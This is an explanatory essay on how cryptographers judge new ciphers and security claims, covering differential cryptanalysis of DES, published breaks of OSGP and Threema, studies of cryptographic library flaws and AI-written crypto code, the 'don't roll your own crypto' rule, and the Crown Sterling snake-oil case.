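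Schneier thought that only inventors who had published attacks could give a useful opinion of their own ciphers. His *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000) gave newcomers a syllabus. A student reads a cipher's description and spends at least a week trying to break the cipher, then skims the published attack and tries for at least three more days. Early exercises use versions of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard before AES, weakened to four or six rounds instead of sixteen. The last lesson is to attack the AES candidates and send NIST the results.

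An inventor might prefer to hire attackers instead. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, describes a client who did this because he considered himself a designer, not an analyst. Schneier's company, Counterpane, broke the client's cipher in a day. He repaired it, and they broke it in two days. They also broke the third version, but the fourth survived the 40 hours in the contract, and the client was satisfied.

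Schneier thought that the client was in one way worse off. Any competent cryptographer could have seen that the first version was bad, but the fourth came with a written report that Counterpane had failed to break it. The client had revised his cipher until one company could not break it within its budget. This removed the flaws that were quickest to find, but he learned little about the rest. Schneier said that most good systems had developed through repeated breaking and fixing, including IPsec, a set of protocols for protecting internet traffic, but many people had attacked IPsec in public over a long period.

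### What an attacker looks for

Differential cryptanalysis, one of the main attacks on block ciphers, shows what designers can learn from breaking ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed it in the late 1980s and applied it to DES.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. In each round it XORs key bits with part of the message and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. An attacker who tries to follow a single message through the cipher gets stuck at the first S-box, because he doesn't know the key bits that went into it. So he obtains the encryptions of two messages, a and b, that differ in a way he has chosen. With k for the key bits,

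(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b.

The key cancels, as it did in the repeating XOR cipher, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to the S-box without knowing either input.

He then looks for S-boxes that treat some differences unevenly. The 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs with any given difference. If the S-box spread these pairs evenly, each of the 16 possible output differences would occur twice. But Coppersmith (1994) reports in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that when the inputs to the first S-box in DES differ by 110100, the outputs differ by 0010 in eight of the 32 pairs. If the attacker predicts that output difference, he has a one in four chance of being right.

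Next he links such predictions from round to round. An S-box given two identical inputs always produces identical outputs, so only S-boxes with different inputs, called active, reduce his chance of success. He multiplies the chances for all the active S-boxes to estimate the probability p that a pair of messages follows the whole pattern.

Finally, he collects somewhat more than 1/p pairs, so that a few probably follow the pattern. He tries each possible value of the few key bits that affect certain S-boxes in the last round, uses it to undo part of that round, and counts how often the predicted difference appears. The correct value should produce it most often. He can then search for the remaining key bits.

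The best pattern known for DES has three active S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The chance of getting through one active round is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

Biham and Shamir found ways to avoid matching the pattern in four of the sixteen rounds. The other twelve contain six active rounds, so p is about (1/234)^6, or 2^−47.2. This matches their estimate of 2^47.2 chosen messages for the attack, about 160 trillion. That is fewer than the 2^56 possible keys, but the attacker must get someone who holds the key to encrypt all those messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

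Every two extra rounds of DES multiply the data needed for differential cryptanalysis by about 234. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, an early account of the method, Biham and Shamir reported that they could break DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer.

### What a designer does with the attack

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, revealed in 1994 that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They called it the T attack. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), they kept it secret because it worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by publishing it.

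The team chose the S-boxes to make the attack harder. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 input pairs with that difference could produce the same output difference, so each S-box whose inputs differ cuts the attacker's chance by a factor of at least four. If two inputs differ in one bit, their outputs must differ in at least two. The wiring between rounds sends the four output bits of each S-box to six different S-boxes, with some bits going to two, so a small difference spreads to more S-boxes.

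Coppersmith showed that these rules force an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes per round, except in the pattern with three active S-boxes in every second round. The team recognised that this pattern was the best one for an attacker and arranged the S-boxes to reduce its probability to 35/8192, the lowest they could achieve. About sixteen years later, Biham and Shamir used the same pattern to attack DES.

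Other ciphers of the period did much worse. The first version of FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT published in 1987, had four rounds. Sean Murphy later broke it with just 20 chosen messages. Schneier remarks that almost every modern attack seems to work against FEAL.

Knowing about one attack only partly helped the IBM team protect DES against the next. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui introduced linear cryptanalysis, which uses sums of input and output bits that agree noticeably more or less than half the time. The team had checked each S-box output bit separately for such relations but, as far as Coppersmith could remember, had not checked combinations of output bits. He thought checking those would have made DES more resistant to Matsui's attack.

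### The record of experienced attackers

Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed Rijndael, the cipher NIST chose as AES, fit the norm well. In *Rijndael* (2000), they write that they met at the university in Leuven in the summer of 1993 to evaluate a company's secret cipher, and broke it. A confidentiality agreement kept them from publishing that attack, but they published others. Daemen and two colleagues found weak keys in the cipher IDEA, and Rijmen worked with others on attacks against ICE, Akelarre and a weakened version of IDEA. In his doctoral thesis, Rijmen also attacked a five-round version of Blowfish, one of Schneier's ciphers.

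They used this experience to turn the IBM team's way of counting active S-boxes into a general method of design. Daemen and Rijmen (2001), in *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, prove limits on how well differential and linear attacks can work against ciphers built by the method. In AES, any pattern of differences across four rounds has at least 25 active S-boxes, each with a probability of at most 2^−6, so the whole pattern has a probability of at most 2^−150. Only 2^127 pairs of blocks have any given difference. Even an attacker who encrypted every possible block would not expect one pair to follow the pattern. (The limit applies to each pattern separately, and several patterns can lead to the same final difference.)

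Daemen also helped design Keccak, the hash function NIST selected in 2012 for its SHA-3 standard. In 2007 he and Gilles Van Assche, another member of the Keccak team, published a very fast attack on Panama, a hash function Daemen had co-designed nine years earlier. He was able to break his own work once he had new techniques and some years' distance from it.

These successes are weaker evidence for the norm than they look. Many of the teams that lost to Rijndael and Keccak were also experienced attackers, and cryptographers who value such experience helped to judge the entries. To measure the effect of experience, one would have to compare equally well-attacked designs by experienced and inexperienced people, but inexperienced people's designs are rarely attacked thoroughly.

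### MacGuffin

An awkward case from Schneier's own career is MacGuffin, a block cipher that he and Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, presented at a workshop in Leuven in December 1994. *The MacGuffin Block Cipher Algorithm* (Blaze and Schneier, 1994) specifies a 128-bit key and 32 rounds. Each round changes 16 bits of the 64-bit block based on the other 48, whereas a round of DES changes half the block.

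Blaze and Schneier tried to limit the novelty to this structure, so they took the S-boxes from DES. But they needed only two of the four output bits from each S-box, and they dropped the middle two. This removed some of the protection that the IBM team had built in. The first S-box in DES turns the inputs 001100 and 001101 into 1011 and 1101. In MacGuffin both become 11, so the difference disappears. There are 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference and only four possible output differences, so at least one output difference must occur eight times or more. MacGuffin's S-boxes therefore could not do better than a probability of one in four, which had been the worst case in DES.

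Blaze (1994), in *Paper available on new cipher*, announced MacGuffin on a mailing list on 1 December and asked for analysis. Rijmen and Bart Preneel broke it with a differential attack at the workshop, which ran from 14 to 16 December according to dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. Their attack, published as *Cryptanalysis of McGuffin* (Rijmen and Preneel, 1995), appeared in the same proceedings as the design. Schneier himself reported the break in *A Pair of Cryptography Conferences*, where he hoped that the underlying theory was still sound and promised a MacGuffin II. In his later course, he recommends MacGuffin as an exercise and mentions many more attacks that nobody has published.

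MacGuffin does not test the norm well, because neither designer was yet an experienced breaker of block ciphers. Blaze had defeated the wiretapping mechanism of the US government's Clipper encryption chip earlier that year, but without attacking its cipher. The attacks by Schneier that appear on the course's reading list all date from 1996 or later. The MacGuffin paper also did not analyze differential attacks, although Biham and Shamir had published the method years before. The paper would not have met the standard in Schneier's 1998 memo, which told designers to show why their ciphers resist each major known attack.

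KN-Cipher is better evidence that experience does not make a design secure. One of its designers, Lars Knudsen, had already attacked the cipher LOKI and later became one of the most prolific breakers on Schneier's list. He and Kaisa Nyberg proved that KN-Cipher resisted ordinary differential cryptanalysis. In 1997, Knudsen and Thomas Jakobsen broke it with higher-order differentials, which compare larger groups of related messages instead of pairs. Other cryptographers later improved the attack.

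A designer's record of breaking ciphers should therefore persuade cryptographers to examine a design, but not to use it. By the arithmetic given earlier, if a designer would find 80% of flaws, a scheme he could not break still has a 23% chance of being flawed. Blaze and Schneier described MacGuffin as a catalyst for discussion, invited attacks, and declined to recommend it for sensitive data until others had analysed it. Because of their reputation, others quickly tried to break the cipher, and nobody had to rely on it in the meantime.

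### Is the norm unfair to newcomers?

Schneier conceded that the norm might seem unfair, because unknown people cannot publish the designs that would make them known. He replied that they can publish attacks instead. Cryptographers can check an attack without knowing anything about the person who found it, but they have no comparable way to check that a design is secure. If an attack recovers a key on a laptop, they can run it. If it would take 2^110 operations, they can test it on a version of the cipher with fewer rounds and check the calculation that extends it to the full cipher.

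This answers much of the objection, though learning to attack ciphers takes time and access to the literature. Studying thirty of the ciphers in Schneier's course, at ten days each, would take most of a year. Some good designs will go unread because their inventors cannot spare that year. The inventors may lose a great deal, but users lose little because they already have several strong, free ciphers.

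A designer's reputation may attract more reviewers to a scheme, but it can also make them less careful, because they expect a famous designer's work to be secure.

### Attacks found with AI models

The norm rests on the assumption that someone who publishes an attack understands how ciphers fail. That assumption is weaker if a person with little training can get a correct attack from an AI model. The attack still counts against the cipher, because its validity doesn't depend on who found it. But it is poor evidence that the person could design a better cipher, because the person may have learned none of what the IBM team or Daemen and Rijmen learned from their own work.

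Reviewers could ask the designer to explain why the attack works and what change to the cipher would stop it. A model could write those answers too, but a conversation would be harder to fake than a paper. Reviewers could also give less weight to the designer's history and more to the analysis submitted with the design, which they can check. That would help capable newcomers, but it would remove a quick way to limit the number of designs that need checking, just as models are making both designs and plausible analyses easier to produce.

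A designer could also use a model to attack his own scheme, which might reveal flaws he would have missed. If reviewers then used the same model, they would probably miss the same flaws he did, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes. To learn how far to trust the model when it finds no flaws, researchers could test it on ciphers with known breaks, such as those in Schneier's course. They would need to alter the ciphers or write new ones, because the published attacks may be in the model's training data.

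## Is "don't roll your own crypto" good advice?

Most programmers will never design a cipher or spend years attacking other people's. They know Schneier's maxim mainly through a shorter rule, "don't roll your own crypto", meaning that they should use cryptography that experts have designed and examined. Whether the rule is good advice depends on what counts as rolling your own.

### What the rule covers

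A programmer who wants to encrypt the messages in an app can do varying amounts of the work himself. He can invent a primitive, a basic building block such as a cipher or a hash function. He can combine existing primitives into a protocol, which sets out how two parties exchange keys and messages. He can write his own implementation of a published primitive or protocol. Or he can use somebody else's library, though he still has to choose which functions to call and what inputs to give them.

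According to Alex Gaynor's *Philosophies of Cryptographic Libraries* (2024), the rule originally applied only to primitives, such as block ciphers. Gaynor, who maintains a popular cryptographic library, notes that virtually nobody now tries to build a rival to AES. Yet programmers still repeat the rule, often to mean "don't design any element of a cryptographic system". That would rule out a custom format for encrypted backups, or a new implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Gaynor finds this puzzling, because someone who designs encrypted cookies for a website is likely to make different mistakes from someone who designs a block cipher.

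*Actually, You Are Rolling Your Own Crypto* extends the warning to programmers who only call a library. The post is by Galois, a consultancy that sells help with such problems. AES encrypts a single block, so a programmer has to choose a mode for longer messages. The simplest mode, ECB, encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of plaintext give identical ciphertext. CBC and CTR hide the repetition but do not reveal tampering. GCM hides repetition and reveals tampering, but it needs a new number, called a nonce, for each message, and reusing one even once can expose the plaintexts. Tests will not reveal a bad choice, because the output looks random and decrypts correctly in every mode.

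### A home-made primitive in electricity meters

The Open Smart Grid Protocol (OSGP) shows the risk of inventing a primitive. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute made OSGP a standard in 2012, and by 2015 an estimated four million devices used it. OSGP attaches a tag to each message to reveal tampering. A home-made function called the OMA digest computes the tag from the message and a 96-bit key. In *Practical Cryptanalysis of the Open Smart Grid Protocol* (2015), Jovanovic and Neves recovered the whole key after requesting the tags of just 13 messages.

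The digest keeps eight bytes in memory and updates one of them for each byte of the message. The new value starts as the sum of the message byte and the neighbouring byte in memory. The digest then adds the old value rotated one place to the left if the current key bit is 1, or subtracts the old value rotated one place to the right if it is 0.

Suppose an attacker gets the tags of two messages that differ only in the top bit of the ninth byte from the end. When a computer adds bytes, it discards any carry out of the top bit, so the difference stays in the top bit. By the last step, the top bits of all eight bytes in memory differ. That step rotates one of the bytes, to the left if the last key bit is 1 and to the right if it is 0. Only a left rotation moves the difference to the lowest bit, so the attacker can find the key bit by checking whether the lowest bit of that byte differs between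 the two tags.

An attacker who knows the key bit used in a step can also run the step backwards, so he undoes the last step and finds the previous key bit the same way. This takes 97 queries, one for the original message and one for each key bit. Jovanovic and Neves reduced the number to 13 by changing an earlier byte, which reveals eight key bits at a time.

An attacker may not find a device that computes tags for messages of his choice. Another attack needs only one intercepted message and a device that accepts or rejects altered copies of it. The attacker changes three bytes of the ciphertext so that the changes may cancel out inside the digest. If the key bit is 0, one of two alterations always works, which takes 1.5 attempts on average. If both fail, the key bit is 1. Over both cases, the attack averages 1.75 attempts per bit, or 168 for the whole 96-bit key. OSGP derives its encryption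 key from the same 96 bits, so the attacker can then read messages as well as forge them.

Jovanovic and Neves analysed the published specification and did not test actual meters. They used differential cryptanalysis, which Biham and Shamir had published about two decades before OSGP became a standard, so a competent reviewer would probably have found the weakness quickly. We cannot tell from one case how often home-made primitives fail, especially as cryptographers have more reason to publish a spectacular break than a failed attack on an obscure design. But programmers lose very little by following the rule for primitives, because strong, free ones exist for almost every purpose.

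### Sound primitives in an unsound protocol

Threema is a Swiss messaging app with more than 10 million users. Its developers largely obeyed the rule in its original sense, taking their primitives from NaCl, a respected library, but they combined them in their own protocols. *Three Lessons From Threema* (Paterson, Scarlata and Truong, 2023) described seven attacks on Threema, none of which broke a primitive.

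One attack uses the registration procedure, in which a new user's app must prove that it holds her account's private key. The server sends the app a message and a public key, and the app encrypts the message using that public key and its own private key. The app encrypts ordinary messages to other users in the same way, so a malicious server could send Alice's app an incriminating text and Bob's public key. The app would encrypt the text without showing it to her, and the server could later deliver it to Bob as a genuine message from Alice. Registration and messaging each look reasonable alone, but they are unsafe together because they share a key. The researcher Krebs had found this flaw first, and Threema had already fixed it in 2021.

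Another attack uses the app's backups, which contain the user's private key and the nicknames of her contacts. The app compressed each backup before encrypting it, so repeated text made the backup smaller. An attacker can send the user messages under a series of chosen nicknames and watch the size of the encrypted backup. When it shrinks, the nickname probably matches part of the key. In 10,000 simulated attacks, Paterson and colleagues recovered the key about 4,700 times. They estimated that a typical successful attack would require about 11 hours of access to the victim's unlocked phone.

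Most of the attacks required control of Threema's servers or access to a phone, and the two that outsiders could attempt did not by themselves reveal message content. Threema has patched all seven. It had commissioned two security audits beforehand, but the auditors' review of the cryptography only confirmed that the app matched its published description. They did not examine whether the design described was secure.

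Paterson and colleagues conclude that the rule should cover protocols too, but that it is "only useful if good alternatives are available". Threema could have protected the link between app and server with TLS, or with a ready-made protocol from a collection called Noise. Elsewhere, the developers devised their own way to authenticate accompanying information, such as who sent a message and when, partly because the encryption functions in their library, NaCl, have no means of doing so. After the disclosure, Threema fixed several of the flaws with another protocol of its own, which Paterson and colleagues had not audited.

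### Flaws in code that experts maintain

Programmers can also make mistakes when they implement a sound protocol. In February 2014 Apple disclosed that its implementation of TLS contained one duplicated line, which made devices skip a check on the identity of websites. For more than a year, attackers could have impersonated any secure site.

In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) collected 312 flaws that a US government database had listed between 2010 and 2020 for eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Only 27.2% of the flaws they could classify were cryptographic. Another 37.2% were memory-safety errors, such as reading beyond the space set aside for some data. In the published version of the study, *Cryptography in the Wild* (2024), the cryptographic share is 27.5%, and side channels make up a further 19.4%. In libraries written in C and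 C++, memory-safety errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws.

Blessing and colleagues think their results support the rule. In OpenSSL, the most widely used of the libraries, they counted about 1.2 flaws per thousand lines of new code, compared with 0.4 in the Ubuntu operating system and 0.3 in Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. But the figure for Mozilla's cryptographic library was only 0.45, and people have searched OpenSSL unusually hard for flaws. The study also includes no home-made implementations, so it cannot show that they are worse.

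In 2014 Google copied OpenSSL and removed about 70% of the code. Of 59 flaws that were already in OpenSSL but that nobody had yet found, 24 disappeared with the deleted code and 35, or 59%, were in the 30% that remained. Removing unused features therefore helped, but most of the flaws were in the part that Google needed. A programmer who needs only a small part of OpenSSL's 269,000 lines might write his own version because fewer lines should mean fewer flaws, but he would still have to write the code that Google kept, with fewer reviewers and no particular reason to make fewer mistakes.

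### Misusing a good library

In *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined 269 cryptographic flaws that became public between January 2011 and May 2014. Of these, 223 (83%) were in individual applications and 46 (17%) were in cryptographic libraries.

They describe the application flaws as typically misuses of libraries, but in 79 of the 223, developers had not encrypted the data at all. Without those, applications account for 144 of 190 flaws, or 76%. The most common of the 144 were inadequate checks of the certificates that prove a website's identity (42), weak or obsolete ciphers (35), and secret keys written into the program (25), where anyone with a copy can find them.

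Lazar's and Blessing's studies count different things, so they do not conflict. Lazar and colleagues left out non-cryptographic flaws, including Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL that let attackers read web servers' private memory. Their percentages also give every flaw equal weight, although a flaw in an application usually endangers only that application's users, while one in a library endangers everyone whose software depends on it.

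A programmer can use a carefully built library insecurely. In *You absolutely SHOULD roll your own crypto*, Mann recalls a talented colleague who called AES-GCM correctly except that he never set the nonce, so a program meant to protect health records used a nonce of all zeros every time. GCM XORs each message with a stream of bits that it computes from the key and the nonce. If neither changes, every message gets the same stream, which an attacker can cancel as in the repeating XOR cipher. An outside auditor caught the mistake before the program held any real records.

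### Code written by AI models

Many programmers now ask a language model for such code, and the models often make the same mistakes. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) tested two models on security tasks in Java, with 1,080 programs from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misused a security function in 36.6% of its valid programs, and the older Llama-3.3-70B did so in 58.5%. The failure rate depended heavily on the task. Every valid Llama program for ordinary encryption contained a misuse, but none of its programs for digital signatures did.

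Asking a language model for secure code does not solve the problem. In *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for cryptographic code, between 56% and 89% of the results were vulnerable even when the prompt requested security. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that models repeated human patterns of misuse and called library functions that do not exist. An invented function usually stops a program from compiling, so it is less dangerous than a reused nonce, which causes no error.

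It is harder to tell whether models do better or worse than people. The Rust study cites an analysis by Egele and colleagues in which 88% of 11,748 Android apps misused at least one cryptographic function. But the percentages are not comparable, because an app may call many such functions, while a test program usually performs one task.

*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) describes one way to improve the models. It compares a model's internal activity on 48,000 pairs of programs, one insecure and one corrected, and extracts the pattern that the corrections have in common. Adding this pattern to the model's activity while it writes raised the share of secure results by 5 to 15 percentage points across five models. Even if the largest gain carried over to GPT-5.5's Java programs, more than a fifth would still contain a misuse.

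A programmer who accepts code that calls a reputable library may believe he is following the "don't roll your own crypto" rule, because he invented nothing. He still needs a reviewer who knows how people misuse that library.

### Objections to the rule

Critics of the rule object that developers often have no choice. Gaynor points out that few ready-made cryptographic systems fit together easily. Galois adds that developers rarely find a protocol that suits their needs exactly, and the rule does not give them an alternative.

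Library designers can help by leaving programmers fewer decisions. Lazar and colleagues describe Keyczar, a library whose encryption interface has two operations, encrypt and decrypt. It chooses the cipher and settings, adds protection against tampering, and keeps keys out of the program. *Common Misuses of Python Crypto APIs in the Wild* summarises an experiment with 256 Python developers, in which a simple interface helped them write secure code for simple cryptographic tasks. Gaynor also favours libraries that offer one right answer for each purpose, but concedes they are often useless for communicating with existing systems, which may require an older algorithm. Simple interfaces therefore mean that fewer developers must improvise, but those who do still need expert review.

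Another objection is that the rule warns against the wrong danger. Hardly anyone invents ciphers, on this view, and most flaws come from memory errors, unchecked certificates and unencrypted data, which a programmer may overlook if he thinks using AES is enough. The flaw counts support this objection when people understand the rule in its original sense. But they do not show that the original rule was unnecessary, since home-made ciphers may cause few failures partly because programmers have heeded it.

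Mann complains that programmers who treat cryptography as magic never learn how it fails. He thinks everyone who works with it should build toy versions, and says he learned where mistakes occur from writing a simple cipher and from readers' criticism of it. In a comment on Schneier's post about OSGP, Scott Arciszewski similarly worried that mockery would put off beginners. He thought OSGP's designers were wrong to publish and use unvetted code, but not to write it. This objection doesn't conflict with cryptographers' advice. Mann says nobody should use home-grown cryptography in a real product without professional expertise and proofs, and Schneier's own course has students learn by attacking ciphers.

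The hardest objection to answer is that the rule concentrates risk. When researchers disclosed Heartbleed in 2014, up to 66% of websites were vulnerable. If each site had used its own code, no single flaw could have exposed so many.

However, separate code would probably expose more companies in total. Suppose 1,000 companies share a library with a 1% chance each year of a flaw that exposes them all. An average of 10 companies a year would be exposed, although in most years none would be. If each company wrote its own code and had a 20% chance each year of a comparable flaw, about 200 would be exposed every year. A company that cares only about its own users should choose the library. A government may reasonably worry about the rare year in which all 1,000 are exposed at once, and it could reduce that risk by supporting several well-reviewed libraries.

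Governments and companies can also pay for more thorough checking of the libraries everyone shares. Lazar and colleagues describe tools that prove an implementation matches its specification, though in 2014 many of these could handle only fixed-length inputs. Firefox and Chrome have since adopted machine-checked code for some cryptographic operations. Such proofs can keep errors like Apple's duplicated line out of the code they cover, but they cannot stop an application from calling that code with the wrong nonce.

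### A more useful rule

Galois advises developers to "use the biggest pre-built building blocks possible" that meet their needs, and the evidence supports this better than it supports "don't roll your own crypto" alone. A developer who needs a secure connection should use an existing implementation of TLS rather than build a protocol from AES and a hash function. If he has to call the primitives himself, he should choose a library with few settings and ask someone who knows its common misuses to check the code, whether he or a model wrote it.

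A designer should create a new protocol only when no established one fits, and he should then have cryptographers attack the design before anyone relies on it. An audit that compares the code with the specification, like Threema's, is not enough. The prohibition should stay nearly absolute for primitives, because a new one needs years of public attack and a product team can almost always use an old one. He can still write ciphers, protocols or implementations to learn how they work, as long as he does not protect anyone's data with them.

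## How can an outsider recognise a security claim that nobody has checked?

A developer who wants to rely on experts' work still has to recognise it. Most buyers cannot judge an encryption product by examining it, because good and worthless programs both turn a file into gibberish and restore it with the right password. Cryptographers call products sold on untested claims "snake oil", after the cure-alls sold at American travelling medicine shows. Citizendium's *Talk:Snake oil (cryptography)* (2008), a discussion among editors of an online encyclopedia, traces the term in cryptography back to the 1994 documentation for PGP, Zimmermann's email program.

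In July 1996 Robert Rothenburg, writing as "Deranged Mutant", posted *A Snake-Oil FAQ* to a mailing list and asked for improvements. Matt Curtin, with help from Blaze and others, expanded it into *Snake Oil Warning Signs* (Curtin, 1998), which tells non-experts what to look for in a vendor's advertising. Schneier published his own list of nine signs in February 1999. He thought most bad products came from well-meaning people, and he used his maxim to explain why: they have an idea, cannot break it, and start selling it.

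### What the signs have in common

Both lists warn against secret methods. Outsiders cannot look for flaws in a cipher they cannot read, so nobody has looked except the vendor's staff and anyone they hired. Vendors often reply that publication would help hackers, but Curtin points out that hackers can work out the method from the program itself. According to Schneier, someone who did this found that the company Axent had passed off XOR as real encryption. Secrecy therefore hinders unpaid reviewers more than thieves, who have a better reason to take the program apart.

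Some vendors describe their methods in words that mean nothing to cryptographers. An advertisement sent to Schneier promised a "unique in-house developed incremental base shift algorithm". Cryptographers share a vocabulary because they read one another's papers, so an inventor who does not know it has probably not read about the attacks either. New mathematics may be clear and correct, but nobody has yet spent years attacking ciphers that use it. Curtin compares a new cipher to a new drug, except that a bad drug makes people ill, while users of a bad cipher may never learn that someone is reading their messages.

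Very long keys suggest that no competent person has advised the vendor. The company Meganet advertised keys of a million bits and mocked competitors for offering 160 at most. Key length protects only against an attacker who tries every key. In slides for a 2025 conference, the security researcher Peter Gutmann put the practical limit of computation at about 2^110 operations and noted that all the world's Bitcoin machines compute about 2^94 hashes a year. Trying 2^128 keys at that rate would take 17 billion years, so a million-bit key has no practical advantage over a 128-bit one.

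Cryptographers whose cipher has faced serious attack can name the attackers and report how many rounds they broke. A vendor without such results has to use words like "unbreakable" or "military-grade". Schneier mentions UBE98, short for "unbreakable encryption", which someone broke in a day. Favourable press reviews are no substitute for such results, because few journalists can analyse a cipher. Reviewers gave high ratings to WinXFiles, an image viewer that stored the user's password in each encrypted file and disguised it with numbers computed from a single byte. An attacker could recover the password by trying at most 256 values.

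A claim to use the one-time pad can mislead buyers more subtly, because Shannon's proof of the pad's security is valid. The proof requires a fresh random key as long as the message, and few customers would put up with exchanging one every time, so a vendor may generate the pad from a short key instead. Suppose a program expands a 128-bit key into a pad for a one-megabyte file. There are 2^8,000,000 possible pads of that length, but the program can produce at most 2^128 of them. Shannon's proof no longer applies, and the security depends on the method of expansion, which is an ordinary cipher that perhaps nobody has examined.

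Schneier also counts contests that offer a prize for breaking the product as a warning sign.

### Crown Sterling

In 2019 the Californian company Crown Sterling showed most of these signs within a few months. It claimed to have found a weakness in RSA, a widely used public-key scheme. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

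In March 2019, the company's founder, Robert Grant, and the physicist Talal Ghannam had published *Accurate and Infinite Prime Prediction from Novel Quasi-Prime Analytical Methodology*. The paper describes a multiplication table whose top and side list only numbers that are not multiples of 2 or 3. To factor a number, one finds it in the table and reads the factors from the edges, so 143 is where the row for 11 meets the column for 13. This works, but it only restates the problem, because the hard part is finding the number in the table.

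Grant and Ghannam estimate that their rules leave about 27% of numbers to search. A 2,048-bit RSA key has primes of about 1,024 bits, so the rules reduce about 2^1024 candidates to about 2^1022. They also say that the company has a search algorithm with "excellent" results, but they do not describe it or give any figures. One of the rules is also wrong. Under it, the two prime factors of a number ending in 1 must either end in 3 and 7 or both end in 1, but the paper's own table includes 551, which is 19 × 29.

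Crown Sterling paid $115,000 to sponsor Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, and the price included a talk. On 8 August Grant presented the discovery and a product called TIME AI, which the company described as "quantum AI encryption software" that drew on "music's infinite variability". SecurityWeek's *Company Sues Black Hat Conference Over Mocked Presentation* noted that the company's website did not explain how TIME AI worked. Audience members heckled Grant. Gizmodo (2019) reported that Black Hat then removed the talk from its website and promised stricter vetting.

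The company sued the conference's organiser and ten unnamed people. In its complaint, Crown Sterling (2019) objected that Black Hat had received the talk's title and related links well in advance and had asked no questions about them. If so, nobody there had checked the talk's content, and the conference's reputation was no evidence for its claims. The company had also publicised the paper's appearance on a website run by Cornell University, but that site accepts papers without peer review.

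Schneier, in *The Doghouse*, called the company "complete and utter snake oil" and matched its claims to his list from twenty years before. He found meaningless mathematical language, new mathematics, ignorance of the field and unsupported assertions. The company had told journalists that publishing its method of breaking encryption would be irresponsible. Mark Carney, a PhD student, refuted the paper, and Schneier judged that most of it was wrong and the rest was not new.

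At a demonstration in September 2019, Crown Sterling's developers created two 256-bit RSA keys and broke them in about 50 seconds. But nobody had ever considered RSA keys of that length secure. Schneier (2019) pointed out in *Crown Sterling Claims to Factor RSA Keylengths First Factored Twenty Years Ago* that RSA's inventors set a 426-bit challenge in 1977 and that others solved it in 1994. The company also claimed that it could break 512-bit keys in five hours, but it did not demonstrate this, and researchers had first broken a key of that length in 1999.

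According to Enterprise Times' *Crown Sterling breaks RSA Asymmetric public keys*, Nicholas Weaver, a researcher in Berkeley, recognised a line on the screen in the video of the event as output from CADO-NFS, a free program for factoring numbers. Grant admitted that the computation had run on a server, not on a laptop as the company had claimed. Schneier told the company to factor one of the published RSA challenge numbers that nobody had yet factored, which would have proved its claim without revealing its method. Hallam-Baker (2019), in *Crown Sterling debunked*, likewise asked why the company had not solved the 1,024-bit challenge.

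The lawsuit ended in April 2020 with a confidential settlement. In the joint announcement (Crown Sterling, 2020), the conference's owner stated that, to its knowledge, the talk had complied with Black Hat's code of conduct and sponsorship agreement, but it did not vouch for the talk's mathematics.

### "Quantum-proof"

Hallam-Baker also predicted a wave of snake oil related to quantum computers, and Crown Sterling soon moved into that market. In 2021 *Crown Sterling Announces Successful MainNet of Quantum-Resistant Crypto Token*, from the financial adviser Sarson Funds, advertised Crown Sterling's digital token as the world's first "quantum-resistant" asset. Sarson Funds also promoted CrownEncryptOTP as a way to use the security of one-time pads in everyday life. In July 2026 the token's page on CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, still described "quantum-proof" products that relied on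 machine learning and irrational numbers.

A buyer will find "quantum-proof" harder to dismiss than "unbreakable", because a large enough quantum computer really could factor RSA numbers. NIST has published standards for post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist attackers with such machines. A vendor who uses one of these schemes can name it, and the buyer can then look up who has attacked it and how far they got. A buyer who is told only that a product is "quantum-proof" has no scheme to look up.

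Using irrational numbers is not evidence that a scheme is secure. The digits of √2 never settle into a repeating pattern, but anyone can compute them. If a program takes its pad from digits like these, an attacker only has to discover which number it used and where it started. Even a long pad is therefore no harder to guess than the number and starting point.

### False alarms

Schneier warned that his signs were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for separating good cryptography from bad, and some sound schemes would have failed his test. The NSA designed Skipjack, the cipher in the Clipper chip, in secret and let only a small panel of outsiders examine it before publishing it in 1998. Within months cryptographers had broken 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody is known to have broken the full cipher. A buyer in 1995 would still have been right to distrust Skipjack, because he could not have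 distinguished it from a worthless secret cipher.

Schneier's examples of suspiciously new mathematics include coding theory, the study of how to correct errors in transmitted data. But Robert McEliece had based a public-key scheme on coding theory in 1978, and with larger keys than he first proposed, it still resists every known attack. In 2025 NIST selected HQC, another scheme based on coding theory, for standardisation. Public keys in the modern version of McEliece's scheme have at least two million bits, so a buyer who took Schneier's warning about ridiculous key lengths too literally would reject it for its key length too. To avoid this mistake, the buyer would need to know that a public key and a cipher's secret key have different purposes, so their lengths are not comparable.

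Unknown authors have sometimes been right. In 1974, Ralph Merkle was a student when he worked out how two people could agree on a secret key while others listened to everything they sent. His method was slow but sound. A journal rejected his paper after a referee judged it outside the mainstream of cryptography, and did not publish it until 1978. RSA's inventors set a public challenge, which is on Schneier's list of warning signs. Genuine one-time pads also exist, and Schneier thought they might work on the teletype hotline between the United States and Russia.

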